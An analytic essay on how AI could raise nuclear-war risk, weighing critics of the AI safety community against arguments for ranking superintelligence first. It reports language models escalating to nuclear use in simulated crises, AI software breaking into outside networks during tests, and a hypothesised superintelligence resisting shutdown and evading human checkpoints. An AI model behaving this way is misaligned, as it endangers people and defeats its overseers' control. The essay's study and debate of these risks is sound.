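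AI could make both weaknesses worse. A planning tool might rank options by military effect and list expected deaths as just one column among many. A tool designed to put the deaths first, or to ask whether anyone had confirmed the warning, could instead counter these weaknesses. There is good evidence for the psychological weaknesses, but the claim that AI will amplify them in a crisis is still a hypothesis. Much of the research on psychic numbing comes from experiments in which ordinary people judge how much help victims deserve, and nobody has observed a head of state using AI in a nuclear crisis.

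Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* presents Slovic's view that the deceptions of AI and of our own minds may together make nuclear wars inevitable unless states eliminate the weapons. A hypothesis is weak support for so strong a claim, though one could favour abolition on the basis of a much weaker claim.

### Forged evidence

Erin Dumbacher fears that a deepfake, a realistic forgery of video, images or sound, might convince the leader of a nuclear state that an enemy is about to strike first. The Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg relayed her analysis for *Foreign Affairs* in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*. In 2022 a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023 another made people believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation.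 Dumbacher adds that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

A cruder fake has already fooled an official of a nuclear state. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and nothing more came of it. The episode suggests that a forgery can easily get a reaction from a senior official, but that the reaction is unlikely to lead to a launch, at least when the two countries are not already in a crisis.

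Forgery is more dangerous in combination with a false alarm. In the invented example, an alarm meant only a 9 percent chance of attack because an attack was so unlikely to begin with. If a convincing fake video had already persuaded the leader that the chance was 1 in 100, the same alarm would raise the leader's estimate to about 91 percent. A forger could therefore make a false alarm believable without having to fool the warning system.

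### Threats to the forces that retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that it could still hit back after a surprise attack. States protect this ability, called second-strike capability, partly by hiding weapons in submarines or moving them around on trucks. AI could help an enemy find them by combining drone footage, satellite images and other data. Edward Geist, a policy researcher quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), said that autonomous systems could make catastrophic war more likely even without killing anyone.

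A state that fears for its hidden weapons can protect itself in several ways, most of them dangerous. It can build more missiles, let officers further down the chain of command fire them, or plan to launch on warning, which means acting on the kind of alarm that is usually false. In a crisis, it might even strike first while it still can. Maas and colleagues add that a drone sent only to watch a rival's nuclear forces could look like a scout for an attack.

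But finding some of the weapons is much easier than finding all of them. If AI gave an attacker a 90 percent chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, the attacker would find all ten only about 35 percent of the time. A single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Mobile launchers on land may also be hard to find, because some researchers cited by Maas and colleagues think there are too few reliable images of them to train a recognition system well. The defender can also use AI to plan routes or design decoys. Small nuclear powers are more vulnerable. Britain, for example, may have only one armed submarine on patrol, and at the same hypothetical odds an attacker would have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

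Hacking could cause similar fears. Victims often struggle to tell quickly who has broken into a network or why. Some networks carry orders for both conventional and nuclear forces, so an intrusion aimed at conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. A third party could also break in and leave two rivals to blame each other. In 2023 Maas and colleagues saw no evidence that states were systematically using AI in offensive cyber weapons, but this is probably now the most outdated part of their account.

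### Automating a threat on purpose

These mechanisms all involve mistakes or misplaced fears, but a government might also automate part of its nuclear forces to make its threats more believable.

The Soviet Union came close to this in the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still be active in some form. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it would check whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it would treat the leaders as dead and pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

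Schwartz and Horowitz considered a more aggressive use, which was to make threats of nuclear attack more believable. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning, since the other now has to swerve or crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way, because fear of death wouldn't stop it from launching.

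A survey experiment tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has switched it on.

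In September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. They were also more reluctant to defy Putin, with 20 percent strongly opposing an attack, compared with about 11 percent of the others. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens, after removing a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

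The third group was 117 members of the British Parliament, surveyed in October 2024, who each read both versions. Their support for defying the threat was about 9 points lower when it was automated, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases. This is odd because the automated threat was supposed to work by being more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for a machine they could not bargain with, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. Another possibility is that reading both versions led the MPs to guess what the experiment was about and answer accordingly.

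The results are weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. The participants risked nothing by standing firm, and they knew for certain that the system was on, which a real government would have trouble proving. But the experiment does show why a government might be tempted to use automation. In the first study, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, so a government that used it might not face the backlash one would expect. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the systems extremely dangerous and don't recommend them.

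### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on AI and nuclear war, in which three language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

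On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action. Only that model was told it was an accident.

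News reports of the experiment focused on one figure, 95 percent, but disagreed on what it measured. Computer Weekly reported both that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios and that 95 percent of games involved "nuclear signalling". In the paper, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in signalling, which means alerts, posturing and demonstrations without any use of weapons. But King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives 95 percent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons used on the battlefield. Common Dreams quoted Payne himself as saying that such weapons were deployed in almost all games.

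Both statements can be true. In 21 games there are 42 sides, and each model played 14 of them. Payne's percentages for each model correspond to these numbers of sides:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Total, out of 42 | 41 | 32 | 18 | 3 |

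Only one side never signalled, so both sides did in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. The 32 sides that used tactical weapons could also have been spread over 20 games, which would match the university's figure. All-out nuclear war was far rarer than that. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents made its already extreme choices worse. One tactical strike in a long game was enough for the game to count, so the figure also doesn't mean that the models went nuclear in 95 percent of their decisions.

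These results are still alarming, and so are others from the experiment. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, opponents backed down only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline but in every game with one, so a laboratory that tested it only without deadlines might have called it safe.

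The study's design may explain some of these results. Every game had a winner, and a player trying to win has less reason to make concessions than a president whose country is at stake. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games and may also have caused some of the tactical strikes. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The study also had only 21 games, which is very few for comparing three models in seven scenarios.

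Earlier experiments had similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis, and by Payne's account the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Without such a comparison, it's hard to know whether a model is being reckless or the scenario would push anybody towards war.

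Other simulations have produced less frightening results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that models usually turned to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional conventional war, and mostly used them in limited ways against military targets. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining after severe damage. Nuclear use was still common, but it did not automatically lead to all-out war, as some headlines had suggested it would.

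No government has announced plans to put a chatbot in charge of its nuclear weapons, so the experiments matter mostly for what they suggest about the advice a model might give. A model that favours escalation when it plays a leader might also favour it when an officer asks for options, particularly if the officer mentions a deadline. These games cannot show whether it would, or whether the officer would follow its advice.

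### Singer's dissent

P. W. Singer, an American scholar of war and technology, thinks experiments like Payne's study a situation that will never arise. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no government is likely to give a machine control of a nuclear launch, now or in the future.

Singer's main reason for doubting that leaders would let AI start a nuclear war is political. They have too much confidence in their own judgement to let it choose even a Supreme Court justice. Dictators are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Singer also sees little military need. AI is useful in conventional war because it can find and track thousands of moving targets, but nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related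 requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. (A secret project might not appear in published requests.) The technical obstacles are that an enemy could manipulate the system's data and that the system would have no past nuclear wars to learn from.

Singer is probably right about a leader who is alive and able to decide. Dead Hand is a harder case because its designers were planning for a time when the leaders were dead. A ruler who would never share the decision might still want to ensure retaliation, though even the Soviet system left the last step to a person. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* also suggests that leaders might let AI decide in order to escape the judgement of history, but it gives no example of a leader who has thought this way. The temptation that Schwartz and Horowitz describe is a better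 objection to Singer, because a leader might automate a threat hoping never to carry it out.

Singer believes AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed at which machines operate.

On arms racing, he argues that leaders treat AI as a contest in which second place is worthless. In earlier races, a country could be behind and still be safe. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, and the smaller fleet remained a serious threat. China deters the United States today with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. If governments believe that even a small lead in AI could be decisive and permanent, they will see each advance by a rival as an emergency. A race to build superintelligence might also create nuclear dangers of its own. But such fear doesn't have to end in war. The United States and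 the Soviet Union raced each other for four decades without fighting a nuclear war.

Governments may miscalculate partly because they are deceived and partly because they have no good way to tell how an enemy's AI would perform in battle. They can count ships and missiles, but even counting is not always reliable. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Before the First World War, many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and Singer hears similar claims about AI now. Two opposing military AI systems may not face a real test against each other until a live crisis, when it is too late to learn from the result.

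Singer uses "machine speed" to describe weapons that leave people less time to think. Hypersonic glide weapons use what he calls AI-enabled technologies to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so they get much closer before radar detects them. He estimates that this could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them, which they could not have done in ten minutes. Singer may be blaming AI too much, though. Satellites can still detect the heat of a hypersonic weapon's launch, and submarines close to a coast could already cut warning times to around ten minutes during the Cold War. Engineers were also testing manoeuvrable warheads long before today's AI existed.

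## The critics' case that AI safety looks at the wrong danger

Singer, Slovic and Lin all think that people using today's AI could start a nuclear war. That could be true even if the AI safety community has done nothing wrong. Other critics accuse the community of choosing the wrong danger to worry about. Some think it did so for money or out of loyalty to the United States, and some think its work makes military software less safe.

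Critics made this accusation before the ship incident, when they had no incident involving two nuclear powers to cite. In September 2023, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment described claims that superintelligence was imminent as speculative and technically disputed. They warned leaders that acting on such claims could divert resources from more certain problems, lead to risky policies and shut important voices out of the debate.

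### A known route to war and a vague one to extinction

Anyone can see how the false report about the Chinese ship might have led to shooting. Biddle complains that nobody explains as clearly how a language model could kill everyone. Some people speculate about a new bioweapon and others about thousands of AI agents hacking all vital infrastructure at once, but the details remain vague. Yet the extinction warnings prompted calls for a law requiring an emergency "kill switch" and a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development, while few people were questioning the Pentagon.

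Biddle could have said more about those two proposals. A kill switch is for software that has escaped control, but the analyst's chatbot was answering the analyst's question. If AI development had halted, the analyst would still have had the same chatbot. Preventing another false report would require different rules, such as a requirement to label any intelligence that AI helped to write.

But only the beginning of Biddle's route is documented, and the later steps, from a boarding to a nuclear war that nobody survives, are as speculative as the bioweapon. The feared loss of control also has a documented beginning. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other organisations' networks during tests. Biddle compares this to a guided missile that veers off course after launch, and objects to treating it as a sign of bad intentions. A columnist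 for ITWeb, a South African technology publication, similarly argues that "gone rogue" is misleading, because people gave the software its permissions and access.

The critics are right that the break-ins can be explained without malice. But the argument for worrying about superintelligence doesn't assume malice either, only a capable machine that pursues something its makers didn't want. A missile that veers off course is a fair analogy for such a machine.

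The AI safety community does recognize the danger of nuclear war. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". But this wording lists AI and nuclear war as separate risks, while Biddle worries that AI could cause a nuclear war.

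### What a caught error shows

People caught the false report before anyone boarded the ship, so a defender of the military could cite the incident as proof that its safeguards work. It is very thin proof. Suppose someone knows nothing about how often such a check succeeds, and starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success next time at

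(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

One catch in one trial gives a 2/3 chance of catching the next such report, which leaves a one in three chance that it gets through. If officials could show 30 similar catches and no misses, that chance would fall to 1/32, or about 3 percent.

Officials may well have such a record, since armed forces were reviewing doubtful intelligence long before chatbots existed. Reporters are unlikely to hear about an error that a supervisor corrects on the first morning, and they heard about this one because it went so far. But that also counts against the safeguards. Everyone who read the report before the late review let it pass, and at Minab nobody caught the error.

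### Overselling the software

Critics also use the ship incident to argue more directly that talk of superintelligence encourages people to trust bad software. 24ur's *Umetna inteligenca skoraj povzročila tretjo svetovno vojno*, a Slovenian report relaying the argument in the *Guardian*, blames the near miss on the government's dependence on error-prone systems that their makers market as almost superintelligent. Prospect's version of the charge is that AI's boosters and doomsayers are more alike than they look, because both proclaim how powerful the technology is.

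If true, this would be serious, because the extinction warnings would be a cause of automation bias. But nobody has reported what the analyst believed about the chatbot, and the warnings might have the opposite effect, since a person who has heard that AI may deceive its users has a reason to check the cargo manifest. To settle this fairly cheaply, researchers could have analysts read an advertisement, an extinction warning or neither, give them all the same wrong answer, and count how many go back to the original documents.

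### The missing "bad actor"

In Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an AI researcher argues that when people in the field discuss misuse by "bad actors", they never mean their own defence ministry. They usually mean an individual who asks a chatbot how to make a bioweapon. The US Department of Defense, however, spends more on AI weapons than anyone else, and software that steers vehicles or recognises objects is far more directly useful in a weapon than a chatbot is. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed what frightened him about AI, his first item was similarly that "a bad guy gets super intelligence first", as quoted in World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*.

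The researcher's most disturbing example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. Engineers trained it on people with known links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked others who behaved similarly, and a person approved each name with little scrutiny before an attack. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a target arrived at the family home. Israel has nuclear weapons and Hamas doesn't, so we can't infer much about nuclear war from Lavender, but it is good evidence that a government can do great harm with software that works much as its users intended.

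The *Current Affairs* researcher offers two explanations for the silence, one of which is money. Carnegie Mellon University alone has more than 20 contracts with the Defense Department, including over $3 million for reconnaissance tools to increase soldiers' "lethality and survivability". Most AI conferences ask authors to comment on the potential harms of their work, and researchers with Army grants are unlikely to write that their work could kill people. Common Dreams' *AI as War, Surveillance, and Environmental Disaster* recounts that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for advanced computing since the Cold War, including the network that became the internet.

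The explanation is plausible, but a list of grants doesn't establish it. The obvious test would be to compare the harm statements in papers with and without military funding, and the *Current Affairs* researcher reports no such comparison. A grant for reconnaissance tools also doesn't show that the people who write about superintelligence receive Pentagon funding.

The other explanation is national loyalty, which is better supported because the evidence comes from public statements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies may be able to turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". If the United States must win for the world to be safe, it is hard to count its own armed forces among the threats, and restricting chip exports to China can be mistaken for an ethical policy. The *Current Affairs* researcher thinks China would never accept such an outcome, given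 its memory of Western naval power in the Opium Wars, and expects the strategy to prolong the arms race.

#### AI ethics or AI safety?

The *Current Affairs* argument uses the name "AI Ethics" for what are roughly the two camps that quarrelled over the pause letter in 2023. One camp fears that AI will deceive or disobey people, which is the usual concern of AI safety. The other worries about problems such as biased chatbots, which is AI ethics in the ordinary sense. If "AI ethics" includes Gebru and Bender, it's wrong to say that the movement makes essentially no mention of war, since their *Guardian* article used the ship incident to warn about unreliable AI.

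The charge of neglect is fairer when aimed only at AI safety, but it still has exceptions. In an interview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Paul Scharre discussed Petrov's false alarm and how anyone could end a war fought at superhuman speed. Maas and colleagues had set out their six pathways to nuclear escalation in 2023.

Anthropic fits neither explanation well. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the company refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned it. The refusal offended the American military and put the company's government business at risk, even though Anthropic's head hopes for a durable American advantage.

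But the refusal concerned autonomous weapons, and a rule against those would not stop an analyst from asking a chatbot about a cargo manifest. Other companies were willing to work with the military. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let it use the Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon joined a partnership with the department in May. The argument over Anthropic's red lines soon turned to national advantage, with security analysts on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* discussing how China benefits from the company's blacklisting.

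### If the warnings are good for business

Critics of very different politics suspect AI companies of using fear to their own advantage. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, frightened politicians will pass rules that only the largest existing companies can afford to follow. From the left, Richard Seymour calls the inflated threat corporate hype. The ITWeb columnist adds that companies can benefit without writing the rules themselves, by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts.

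All of this could be true and the warnings could be true as well. Take an invented figure of 5 percent for the chance that advanced AI threatens humanity, before anyone in the industry has spoken. Suppose insiders would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the threat were real. If they would raise it just as often without a threat, because alarm is good for business, then their warning is worthless as evidence and the chance stays at 5 percent. If they would raise it only 30 percent of the time without a threat, the chance goes up to about 14 percent:

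(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14

A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't lower the chance below 5 percent unless people are more likely to warn of danger when there is none than when there is. Someone who rejects the warnings still needs an argument about the AI systems themselves.

Coxon's warning is also hard to explain as marketing. He had resigned, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and he wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Prospect's explanation, that the industry has come to believe its own myth, fits people like him better than fraud does. Sincere people can be wrong about what they are building, which is a reason to ask for evidence both from insiders who fear the danger and from those who think it is small.

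If the warnings are true, the companies look worse, because they would be building something they believe might kill everyone while helping to decide how governments supervise them. The worry about regulatory capture would then justify keeping the companies out of drafting the rules, but not doing without rules.

The ITWeb columnist's own analogies support that reading. Tobacco companies worked to weaken public health measures, and a major fossil fuel producer publicly contradicted its own climate projections. These companies played down a danger, whereas AI researchers are warning of one. The columnist also cites the Y2K scare, when people predicted that a fault in how computers stored dates would cause an apocalypse in 2000. Engineers did a great deal of work to fix the fault, partly because of the warnings.

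### The borrowed language of safety engineering

Khlaaf and West (2025) make the most technical complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They argue that AI laboratories and AI safety organisations have borrowed terms from safety engineering and changed their meaning in ways that let unsafe software into the armed forces. They call this "safety revisionism".

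The older discipline grew up around nuclear power during the Cold War. One of its founders, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the atomic bomb. He proposed that the risk from a nuclear plant should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim far lower. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much was acceptable.

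Under these standards, engineers start with a tolerable rate for a particular accident. They work out how the system could cause it and how reliable each protection has to be. They then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and West give the usual scale for the reliability of a protection:

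| Safety Integrity Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In an invented example, a chemical reactor without protection would overheat dangerously once every 10 years, and the public will tolerate one such accident every 50,000 years. The emergency shutdown system must therefore cut the risk by a factor of 5,000. This means it can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02 percent of the time, which puts it at level 3.

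The same reasoning applies to the ship. Suppose AI tools would send commanders ten false reports a year that were each serious enough to start an armed operation, and the government will accept one operation started by a false report every 100 years. The checks on those reports can then miss no more than 1 in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident of that, testers would have to plant about 3,000 realistic false reports and see the checks catch every one. Officials noticing an error on a second look is much weaker evidence of safety.

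Khlaaf and West think AI companies assess safety in the wrong order. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, derives a target from a "safety case", but a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. Some promises, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", include no numerical target.

"Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security it is a staged attack on an organisation to test whether its staff detect it and respond. In AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model and then adjusting the model. This testing reveals little about what happens when a tired officer relies on the model.

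Khlaaf and West compare AI testing with aircraft certification. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and no certificate covers vehicles in general. A good score on a set of puzzles is closer to that kind of general certificate, and it doesn't show that a model can select targets or interpret military intelligence.

The critics cite Task Force Lima as a military example. The Pentagon set it up to work out how to evaluate AI models, but it tested general capabilities instead of following the established procedures, and it ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

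The changed vocabulary may also be politically harmful. Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things like reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety." Khlaaf and West reply that safety engineering is what makes a power plant reliable. They think "safety" now sounds so much like speculation about runaway machines that a politician can dismiss it while demanding the reliability that safety engineering provides.

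#### Did the words lower the standards?

Khlaaf and West describe how an official might mistake a company's "safety case" for the traditional kind and approve a bad system, but they don't identify an official who did. Hegseth's strategy, which aimed to remove bureaucratic barriers, suggests that the Pentagon would have sought speed whatever the laboratories called their tests.

The critics also attribute arms-race thinking to "AI safety" proponents generally, though this description fits Amodei much better than it fits the signers of the pause letter.

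General tests are also useful because a chatbot, unlike a chemical plant, has millions of uses, and somebody has to find out what it can do before anyone chooses one. Such tests could reveal that a model can help make a bioweapon, which a safety case for reading cargo manifests would not. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be useful when evaluators combine them with systematic safety methods, so the disagreement is partly about whether a general test can replace a specific one. They are plainly right that it can't. Treating it as a replacement repeats the mistake that officials described at Minab, where people relied on Maven for a check it wasn't performing.

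Their refusal to use human performance as the standard is harder to defend. They reject it because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, which is a good reason to study its failures separately. But a commander has to choose between an analyst with the tool and an analyst without it. If the analyst alone makes more serious mistakes, a strict threshold for the software could leave the command worse off.

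### South Asia's more ordinary risks

*AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, is by Sahar Khan, an independent analyst of South Asian security. She writes that the real risk in South Asia comes from ordinary weapons, not "a science-fiction scenario where machines start wars". A radar could misidentify an object, or an enemy could feed it a false signal, and an automated air-defence system would respond within seconds. If the other side retaliates before anyone has checked what happened, the fighting may escalate faster than politicians can respond.

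Drones make this more likely, because it's often unclear who launched one. Cross-border drone incidents are now routine between India and Pakistan, and armed groups that neither government fully controls may also be involved. Both countries are also adding AI to the surveillance that can find bases and missile units. Khan points out that this could make leaders doubt that their forces would survive an attack, even if AI is kept out of nuclear command and control.

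Khan never mentions the AI safety community, so it would be unfair to count her as an opponent. She also describes what could happen rather than an AI error that has already brought India and Pakistan closer to nuclear use. Her work adds to the critics' case because safety tests at an American laboratory do nothing about an Indian air-defence network or a Pakistani drone. Only the two governments can adopt her remedies, such as a hotline for drone incidents and a rule that crews of automated air defences pause and verify before they widen an attack. These remedies are modest, and a government could adopt all of them while fully believing the extinction warnings.

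### Where the critics disagree

The critics disagree about whether military AI is dangerous because it fails or because it works. Gebru, Bender, Khlaaf and West mostly blame unreliable software. If they are right, proper testing would remove much of the danger, and Khlaaf and West argue that testing would also make the American military stronger. The writer in The Nation is more worried about AI that obeys. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have sent bombs to people's homes. Khan fears both. Better testing might stop a radar from mistaking a bird for a missile, but it would also give each side better surveillance of the other's nuclear forces, which she thinks could start a war.

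The critics also disagree about chatbots. The Current Affairs researcher thinks it's obvious that large language models have little current military value, and so regards American limits on the chips that run them as a pointless provocation of China. But Biddle's whole case depends on an incident in which a language model nearly sent armed men onto a Chinese ship. If he is right about the incident, the laboratories' chatbots are already military technology, and the laboratories can't treat military AI as outside their field.

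The critics disagree most deeply about superintelligence itself. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build it, that nobody knows whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Torres (2026) also treats the ship incident as a warning in *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, but thinks that even a superintelligence its makers considered safe would most likely lead to human extinction. If Newport is right, the AI safety community is preparing for a machine that may never exist, whereas Torres's view implies that the danger is real and the community's mistake is trying to build a safe version.

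## The case for ranking superintelligence higher

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the critics that nuclear war is a serious danger. In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on their book's website, they write that the world is "big and troubled enough" for nuclear war, bioterrorism and superintelligence all to be real threats. They still call superintelligence uniquely pressing. Their argument, filled out with points from others who share their ranking, has four premises:

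1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, while a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.
2. Companies are investing in more capable AI at a pace that no other hazard shares.
3. There may be only a few years left in which to act.
4. If people lose a contest with a superior intelligence, nobody will be left to try again.

All four could be true even if military AI is as dangerous as its critics believe, because the argument is only about which danger should come first.

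### Why there might be no survivors

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the fear of extinction. It starts with the control problem, illustrated by King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Whatever the machine's goal, staying switched on, acquiring resources and becoming more capable will help achieve it. A machine that can improve its own design may also become a better designer, and so improve itself again, until it far exceeds human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. When people notice that the machine is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or turn it off, it has a reason to resist, and by then it can plan better than they can.

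A superintelligence that treated human beings as an obstacle would have a reason to kill any who survived its first attack. Nuclear war has no such opponent. Missiles are aimed at cities and bases, and famine after a nuclear winter might kill far more people than the explosions, but nobody would be hunting for the people who survived both.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, objected in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* that nobody has given a plausible account of how a machine could kill everyone. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, tiny artificial bacteria spread through the atmosphere and kill everybody at the same moment. Torres argued that if such stories are defended on the grounds that advanced technology looks like magic to the less advanced, then anything could happen and there is nothing left to discuss.

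A common reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. It's true that predicting the outcome doesn't require knowing the details, but the beginner knows that the champion exists and has seen chess champions win. By 2025 Torres had come to agree, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but doubted that anyone was close to building one.

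Other doubters expect people to step in before things get that far. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is simply that nobody should build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Blake Richards and others point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, so it would have a reason to keep people alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since become more worried.)

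Swoboda and colleagues think these checkpoints are useful before anyone builds a superintelligence but much less so afterwards, because the machine could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and persuade others to help it. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Something that far surpasses people at nearly everything would of course get past human defences, but a real machine might be superb at programming and still unable to keep a power station running. The argument for extinction is strongest for a machine whose abilities are uniformly very high, and nobody knows whether the first dangerous one would be like that.

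### Money, time and second chances

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that commercial investment sets AI apart from other hazards. Investors aren't spending tens of billions of dollars to create superviruses, they write, and private companies aren't racing to build larger nuclear weapons. If companies were, the risk of nuclear war would be much higher. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine nuclear power plants that become more profitable as their uranium becomes more enriched, until at some unknown level of enrichment they ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In their scenario, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, each saying that it would rather take part than watch.

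The analogy captures a real difference in incentives. States mostly build nuclear warheads hoping never to use them and make no profit from detonating them, whereas an AI company earns more with each more capable model and wouldn't see the threshold before crossing it. But the analogy assumes that a threshold exists and that the companies are heading towards it, which Newport and other sceptics deny. Nuclear danger is changing too, since the nuclear states are modernising their arsenals and China is enlarging its own.

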